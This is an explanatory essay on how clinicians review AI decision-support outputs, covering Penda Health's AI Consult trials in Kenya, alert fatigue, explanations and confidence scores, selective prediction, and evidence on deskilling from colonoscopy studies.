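Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed a safety net called AI Consult. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted a language model's comments on a visit. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct and practical.

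Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model (GPT-4o in the 2025 study). A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

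Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, like the doctor who had already told her patient it was pneumonia. Clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines had the same problem, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The software was also too slow to be useful at first, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

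Penda also had to reduce the number of alerts. In testing, the model gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but would have taken too long to fill in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests the clinics didn't offer, and fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert started a new check on half-finished notes, which produced another alert.

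These changes weren't enough. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. For a comparison group, it ran the software in "shadow mode", recording the alerts those clinicians would have seen. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than in the comparison group. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach colleagues, discussed cases in which an alert had improved care, and showed clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers'. After that, the rate fell substantially.

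Over the whole study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The reviewers didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they saw only the records, so part of the improvement may have been in the note-taking. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

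A clinician can lower her "left in red" rate by correcting her mistakes, but also by following wrong advice or rewording a note until the alert goes away. Ranking staff by this rate encourages all three. A hospital that copies Penda's approach should review a sample of overridden alerts and give clinicians credit for the overrides that were right.

### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

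A later trial tested the same tool more rigorously. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group.

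After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when clinics contribute unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that AI benefits patients, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. Most patients had infections, and treatment failed in only about one in 50, so there was little room for improvement. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest gain in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

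Expert reviewers judged the records in the AI group to be better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of these cases.

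So false alarms can't be the main reason clinicians ignored good advice. Part of the reason may be that good advice is not always practical. The median visit lasted 11 minutes, and a clinician who is advised to take a fuller history, order another test and prescribe a different drug may only change the drug.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

In many other systems, false alarms are the main problem. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after many that were false or unimportant, and a system can cause it even if its accuracy looks good on paper. Suppose a tool looks for a condition that 2% of patients have, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and the tool flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the 980 who don't, which is 98 false alerts. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, or 14%. In general, with prevalence p,

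share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A safety net alerts the clinician only when she seems to have missed something, so she never sees the alerts that agree with her. As a result, a smaller share of the alerts she sees are correct, and that share shrinks further the better she is at diagnosis. Suppose she finds 15 of the 20 cases herself and never suspects the condition in a healthy patient. The safety net can then correctly flag only four of the five cases she missed, but it still produces the 98 false alerts.

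Designers can raise the threshold so that the tool reacts only to stronger evidence. The table shows what would happen if this raised specificity to 99% but lowered sensitivity to 50%.

| Per 1,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, alerts for all patients | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Original threshold, alerts only for cases the doctor missed | 4 | 98 | 4% |
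| Higher threshold, alerts for all patients | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Higher threshold, alerts only for cases the doctor missed | 2.5 | 9.8 | 20% |

As a safety net, the stricter tool finds 2.5 of the five missed cases instead of four, but interrupts the doctor about 12 times instead of 102. The stricter tool finds more of the missed cases if she reads all 12 alerts carefully but only a quarter of the 102, while the original threshold is better if she reads every alert. A designer choosing the threshold therefore has to measure how doctors respond at different alert rates as well as how accurate the model is.

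The German and Kenyan results suggest that whether clinicians act on alerts depends on more than how often the alerts are correct. German radiologists accepted almost half of their alerts, even though perhaps only one in ten pointed to a cancer. At Penda, nine in ten alerts were appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. The German alert appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, concerned a possible cancer, and could be checked by looking again at a marked spot. At Penda, at least a third of visits produced a red alert during the earlier study, and acting on one could mean more questions or a new plan. The two settings differ in many other ways, but clinicians probably take alerts more seriously when they are rare and quick to check.

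### Do clinicians relax behind a net?

A clinician who knows that software will catch her mistakes might take less care over her first decision. The circuit-board experiment doesn't settle this, because its students were checking the robot's work rather than relying on it to check theirs.

Penda's clinicians seem to have been avoiding alerts rather than waiting for them. The share of visits in which they received a red alert at some stage fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study. They may have been learning from the feedback, or learning to write notes that the model wouldn't flag. They were also receiving coaching and seeing their rankings, so a hospital that only installs the software shouldn't expect the same result.

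In the German data, radiologists found fewer cancers among scans the AI had labelled normal in the AI group (20 in 154,891 examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000) than in the control group, where nobody saw the labels (25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans they knew the AI had cleared. However, they referred almost the same share of these scans for discussion in both groups and recalled slightly more of the women in the AI group, which would be unexpected if they had stopped looking. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference could be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of when to use the AI. This comparison also concerns the labels more than the alerts.

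Penda's green tick raises a similar worry, because clinicians can easily come to read "the check has finished" as "the diagnosis is right". Designers added the tick because clinicians were pausing to see whether an alert would come, and it saved them time. But Greengrass argues that software should show doubts and unanswered questions and never declare a clinician's reasoning adequate, because judging that is the clinician's job. A neutral mark labelled "the check has finished" would serve the same purpose with less risk.

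The harm from clinicians relaxing their attention would depend on how they respond to alerts. Suppose a doctor working alone misses ten of every 100 serious problems, and an AI safety net flags 80% of whatever she misses. If she acts on every correct alert, two problems remain undetected, and she would have to miss more than 50 before her patients were worse off than without the AI. If she acts on only half of the correct alerts, six remain, and the benefit disappears once she misses about 17.

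A hospital could use shadow mode to measure this. It would give all its clinicians the same training and coaching, randomly choose half of them to see the alerts, and record everyone's decisions before any alert appears. If the clinicians who expect alerts make worse first decisions than those who know they won't get any, expecting alerts is making them less careful.

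## Can a system show clinicians which of its outputs to doubt?

Review would take less time, and might work better, if the system marked the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 drafted letters, 50 of which contain a serious error, and has time to check 100 properly. If she picks 100 at random, she will see about five of the errors. If she instead checks 100 letters marked by the software, and those include 30 of the errors, she will see all 30. The other 20 errors will go out in the 900 unmarked letters, which she has a reason to skim because the software didn't mark them.

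Designers have tried explaining each output, attaching a confidence rating to it, and withholding outputs that look unreliable. Each method works only if the system's errors look different from its correct answers.

### Heatmaps on X-rays

If a colleague gives a bad reason for a diagnosis, a doctor will probably question the diagnosis. Regulators hoped that explanations from AI would work the same way. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

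*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with heatmaps, coloured overlays showing the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's output. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term disease of the airways) each were to be a cause.

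The clinicians judged two cases without the help of a model and six with a model's predictions. About half of them also saw heatmaps with the predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

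Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two losses ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have given no protection, but a useful amount is also possible.

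These models are now old, but the result still matters because a highlight on the wrong organ is about as clear a warning as a heatmap can give. Most errors would be harder to spot, because a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence, and a bright patch over the lung could accompany either a correct or a mistaken reading of a shadow. Heatmaps may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

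### Explanations in words

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which are easier to challenge than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

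| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists tell good advice from bad.

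The last column doesn't support that conclusion very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. The step-by-step output was itself right more often, and radiologists who saw it were slightly more willing to follow correct diagnoses. In cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. The step-by-step group was still ahead in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but GPT-4 got only four cases wrong in that format, which is too few to show much about catching errors.

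The list's poor result matters to designers because diagnostic software often produces lists. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases, but when the first item was wrong, radiologists mostly stayed with it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. The cases that GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap in results between them. Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not identify the safest format by asking staff which they prefer.

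A written explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen. When it does, a clinician who checks every step of the explanation has checked an argument for the answer, not the process that produced it.

Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more plausible, but the size of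 the drop suggests that physicians treated the presence of a citation as evidence without checking that it settled the question.

Explanations can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a general decision task. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% of the time after also seeing its explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

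Explanations may also make anchoring worse. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred especially strongly to explanations they saw before forming their own judgement.

### What a confidence score means

Reading an explanation takes time, whereas a clinician can take in a number at a glance. The number is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. A system is calibrated if 80% of the outputs it labels "80% confident" are correct, and likewise for every other label:

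P(output is correct | stated confidence is p) = p

Suppose a system makes 1,000 diagnoses and labels 800 of them 95% confident and 200 of them 60% confident. If it is calibrated, 40 of the 800 are wrong and 80 of the 200 are wrong. A doctor who checks only the 200 less confident diagnoses will see two thirds of the errors while checking a fifth of the diagnoses. She will miss the 40 errors among the other 800, even though the 95% label is accurate for that group as a whole.

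If the system is overconfident, the labels can send her to the wrong place. Suppose only 85% of the diagnoses labelled 95% are correct. There are then 120 errors among the 800 that she skips and 80 among the 200 that she checks. Developers often summarise this problem as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

0.8 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.08

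A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful score. In the calibrated example, 880 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right. A system that labelled them all 88% confident would have a calibration error of zero, but its labels wouldn't help the doctor choose which to check. So a buyer should also ask how many of the errors fall in the low-confidence group.

Calibration also depends on the patients. AHRQ's hypothetical sepsis model, trained mostly on intensive-care cases, might be well calibrated in intensive care but badly wrong on an ordinary ward. A hospital therefore has to test the scores on its own patients before its staff rely on them.

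People respond to confidence scores. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's stated certainty was high. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

Scores can also speed up review. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports an experiment in which nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of disease on MRI scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of five, and their average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. This is a good result if they spent less time on correct outlines, but the trust ratings and average times can't show whether they did.

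### A traffic light for language-model advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the best evidence that a confidence cue can help physicians resist bad advice. In this trial, which followed Qazi and colleagues' first one on flawed recommendations, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

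Physicians in the treatment group saw two cues alongside ChatGPT's recommendations. One reported ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to large.

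Under the trial's registered plan, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in a recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendations.

A red light could have helped in two ways. It may have made physicians reread the case and find the error themselves, or they may have treated it as a second opinion from other models and dropped the recommendation without much further thought. Both would raise scores when the light is right. When it is wrong, a physician who just follows the colours will accept a bad recommendation under a green light, and could abandon a correct diagnosis under a red one. A physician who rereads the case may still notice a bad recommendation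 despite the green light.

The trial can't separate these explanations or show how much the reminder about ChatGPT's accuracy contributed, because the same physicians received both cues. A larger trial could give one group only the reminder, another only the light, and a third a light that is sometimes wrong. If physicians in the third group caught errors under green lights about as often as physicians with no light, the light would at least not be replacing their own judgement. Recording how long physicians spent on each case would also help, although more time doesn't always mean a better check.

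Planted errors probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. If GPT-5.1 can diagnose a case correctly, it can easily give a low rating to a recommendation that was deliberately made wrong. But it may well rate its own mistakes highly, and the features of the case that misled it may also mislead the other two models.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange even though one rating is unusually low. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement but would also cause more false warnings.

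### When the system withholds its answer

In selective prediction, the system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong, so that they can't mislead the clinician, and tells her to decide alone. Developers usually estimate the benefit with simulations that assume clinicians will handle a withheld case exactly as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, or none of them. The clinicians had to decide whether to give the standard treatments, which are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

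Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six had at least one AI prediction that was likely to mislead. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced any that were likely to mislead. The table covers only decisions about the conditions for which the AI was usually wrong.

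| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly lowered clinicians' accuracy. Withholding them recovered less than half of the loss, although the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Withholding them also removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment, but it did not reduce missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians left 42 untreated when the AI withheld its prediction and 31 when they had no AI, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving one unnecessarily.

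One likely reason is that clinicians took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. Suppose the AI gives a patient a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia. A doctor may assume that the AI would have flagged pneumonia if there were any sign of it. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm in a questionnaire that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but they may not have remembered this when treating a patient.

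The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. For example, if heart failure is on the screen and explains the breathlessness, the doctor may think of it first, treat it and move on. The clinicians already had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions and choose treatments, even when the AI had deferred on a condition, so cognitive forcing may not fix this.

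The AI's silence may have had little effect. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have missed more treatments later because they were tired or hurrying. False negatives rose by about the same amount whether the AI showed its wrong predictions or withheld them, as one would expect if something else had changed between the early and late cases. A third group that treated all nine patients without AI would have tested this.

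False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only two points among those who had. Clinicians may learn what a deferral means by using such tools. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare such subgroups reliably, so the difference is only a reason to test whether training helps.

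A hospital could avoid showing some of a patient's predictions and hiding others by withholding all of them whenever one looks doubtful. In this study, that would have meant hiding 41 predictions, most of them accurate, to hide 28 that were mostly wrong.

### Choosing what to withhold without the answers

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the patients' known diagnoses, so that they could study how clinicians respond to a deferral separately from how well software picks the cases. Only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. A deployed system has no known diagnoses to compare with, so it has to rely on something like a confidence score. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) illustrates this approach with a model that answers questions about medical images. The model rates its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the system shows only recommendations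 rated 6 or higher.

A rule like this can't pick out a set of yes-or-no predictions that is 90% wrong. If developers could identify such a set, they could reverse its predictions and be right 90% of the time. Once they have made every such reversal, the most doubtful predictions left will be wrong about half the time, so withholding them also hides many correct ones.

Suppose clinicians decide correctly 75% of the time when they see a right prediction, 50% when they see a wrong one and 55% when the system defers. Withholding a wrong prediction then gains five points and withholding a right one loses 20. If q is the share of withheld predictions that are wrong, withholding improves average accuracy only when

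5q > 20(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 80%. If clinicians instead treated silence as neutral and were right 62% of the time, q would have to be above only 52%. The 75% is invented, but the calculation shows how much depends on clinicians' response to a deferral. On these numbers, even neutral silence would not quite pay for a system whose most doubtful predictions are wrong half the time.

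This counts every mistake equally, but a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent unnecessary treatment might still choose to withhold uncertain predictions. Selective prediction also looks better for questions with many possible answers. If a system gives its leading diagnosis only a 20% probability, reversing that diagnosis won't identify the right one, so there may be good reason to show nothing.

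### Errors that come with no warning

Some of a system's errors will have a plausible explanation and a high confidence score, so none of these methods will mark them. A model that has learned to associate old age with pneumonia could be most confident when it wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in a very old patient with clear lungs, because the same flaw produces both the error and the confidence. *Just how sure are you?* describes a similar problem in which a model invents visual findings and then gives a coherent but wrong answer based on them.

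High confidence scores also discourage clinicians from checking outputs. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions labelled 90–99% confident, and presents this as a success. If 95% of those predictions were right, 50 in every 1,000 would be wrong. Clinicians would override 17, so even if all 17 were wrong, 33 errors would get through.

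In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, including wrong ones with low uncertainty scores. The scores alone were not enough to counter the experts' overconfidence in the model. Explaining the uncertainty had mixed effects on their confidence in these wrong classifications. With only five experts, the study illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

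A hospital that uses confidence scores should therefore have someone check the doubtful outputs and a random sample of the confident ones. In the earlier example, 20 random checks among the 800 confident diagnoses would find about one error if the system was calibrated and three if it was overconfident, a difference too small to rely on. With 200 checks, they would find about 10 errors or 30. The doctor was already making that many checks on the doubtful diagnoses, but a hospital could share the extra ones among all the doctors who use the system.

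## Does routine use of AI weaken the skill that checking needs?

A clinician is unlikely to catch an error that comes with no warning unless she could have done the task herself. A radiologist who can no longer recognise a faint tumour will approve a scan that the AI has wrongly cleared, even if she has more time and does the work in a better order.

Some checks need less skill than the original task. A doctor can check a dose in a drafted letter by looking it up, even if she is out of practice at writing letters. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI software can draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The doctor can usually dismiss a box around a harmless fold by looking at it, but to find a polyp that the software hasn't marked, she has to search as thoroughly as she would without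 it.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, or learning it wrong

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey on AI in lung procedures, defines deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing skills because automation has left her with less independent practice. Ong and colleagues are more concerned about "never skilling" and "mis-skilling" in younger doctors. A trainee whose software has marked every fracture since her first week may never learn to find one. She may also learn the software's mistakes, so that if it regularly misses hairline cracks in the wrist, she comes to think they are normal.

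Learning to make the same mistakes as the system is especially bad for clinician review. Suppose a doctor and her software each find 90% of fractures. If their misses are unrelated, she will catch about 90% of the fractures the software misses. If she misses the same ones, she will catch none of them, and a test of her overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### A fall in detection in Poland

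*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of deskilling. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

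The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have withdrawn the camera faster and missed more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal times, and that the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

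Detection on the AI days was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but one would expect software that helps doctors find polyps to raise detection. A change in patients or workload could explain lower detection on both kinds of day, and so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study had no comparison group of centres that had not yet introduced AI.

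The exposure to AI was also short. The 734 AI-assisted procedures in the analysis come to about 39 per doctor, and the doctors still did nearly half of their work unaided. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to have lost a skill that quickly through lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when polyp-detection software was running. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear may search less actively when the software is off. She could probably unlearn such a habit much faster than she could rebuild a lost skill.

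### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table compares the two studies, with results for experienced doctors only.

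| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Later unaided work | On AI-free days, with AI still in use on other days | After the AI had gone |
| AI-assisted procedures per doctor | About 39 | About 134 |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
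| Change in the odds of detection (95% confidence interval) | 31% lower (47% lower to 11% lower) | 7% lower (24% lower to 12% higher) |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a 15% to 20% fall in the odds lies within both confidence intervals. For a doctor who starts at 28%, that would be a drop of about three or four percentage points.

The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a drop of that size. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 procedures per phase in each experience group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The usual formula for the number needed in each phase is

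n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. This gives 1,372 procedures per phase, about twice as many as they planned. The experienced doctors did a little over 1,000 in each phase, and the less experienced ones did only 476 in the last.

The outcomes also differ. The Norwegian doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye, and the trial excluded polyps under 5 mm. If using AI mainly makes doctors worse at finding tiny adenomas, the Polish study would show it and the Norwegian one would not. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). These are so uncommon that the study could have missed a large change, but the result is consistent with the doctors mostly missing growths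 that matter less.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the effect is temporary and fades once the AI is removed. If so, the Norwegian result is not very reassuring for a hospital that plans to keep its AI. When its doctors had to work without it, they would be more like the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is more relevant to such a hospital, because AI stayed in use for three years while some colonoscopies were done without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, among the study's 53 doctors, those who started with high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided procedures, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, overstates the result by calling it the first robust evidence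 that long-term use does not deskill doctors. The study covered one centre, and developers of the software were among the researchers. As Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial also misdescribes the Polish decline, which happened among experienced doctors while the AI was still in use, not after its withdrawal and mainly among less experienced doctors.

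Experienced doctors may well search a little less carefully when their usual AI is off, but nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently. Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal that needs testing. Researchers could test it by randomly choosing which hospitals get AI first, comparing unaided detection at all of them over the same months, and recording withdrawal times.

### Trainees who learn with AI

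The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The final figure was higher than the first because the mix of doctors changed, not because AI had a lasting benefit. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and all three started with below-average detection rates, so doctors with higher starting rates did a larger share of the procedures. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's figure would still have risen to about 36%.

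The result also does not rule out that AI harmed the trainees' learning. Their unaided procedures before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average. Trainees might have improved over that time without AI, and the trial had no group of trainees working without AI for comparison.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors at one Polish centre. Three learned colonoscopy with AI and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised procedures. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that checking the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught trainees to examine the bowel thoroughly.

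This is the opposite of never skilling, but the evidence is weaker than it would usually be with 6,000 patients, because the study compared the training of only six doctors, three in each group. Earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. If individual doctors' rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, two groups of three will differ by at least five percentage points about one time in five, even if the training makes no difference. The trainees also had different mentors.

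The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial's concern that AI could be a crutch, hiding a trainee's weaknesses until it is taken away. Trials that test trainees only while the AI is on can't show whether this happens. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five such trials, found that AI helped trainees detect more adenomas, and named their later unaided performance as the research priority.

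Neither the Norwegian trial nor the study of six doctors tested whether trainees learn the AI's mistakes. Researchers could test this by showing AI-trained and conventionally trained doctors video clips of polyps that the AI fails to mark. If the AI-trained doctors did worse on those clips but equally well on others, they would have learned to miss what the AI misses.

### Notes the doctor didn't write

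Using AI for documentation may affect clinicians' memory as well as their skill. People remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some people read the pair "hot–cold", while others see "hot–c" and must complete the second word. Those who complete the words remember more of them later.

AHRQ worries that a doctor who uses an automated scribe will remember less of the visit because she didn't write the note. This assumes that the effect found in the word-pair experiments carries over to the clinic. The effect may not matter much if she proofreads the note a few minutes after the patient leaves, because the conversation is still fresh. It is more likely to matter if she leaves the day's notes until evening, or if a pharmacist rings a week later about a dose that the software recorded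 wrongly. But a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient, which might help her remember the visit. The word-pair experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Research on other kinds of writing and learning gives some reason for concern. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without it. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that people learn a subject less deeply from AI tools than by finding things out for themselves. Neither finding is about remembering patients. To test that directly, researchers could randomly assign visits to have AI-written or doctor-written notes, then ask the doctors that evening and a week later what they had agreed with each patient. Planting errors in some of the AI-written notes would show whether doctors who remembered more also caught more errors.

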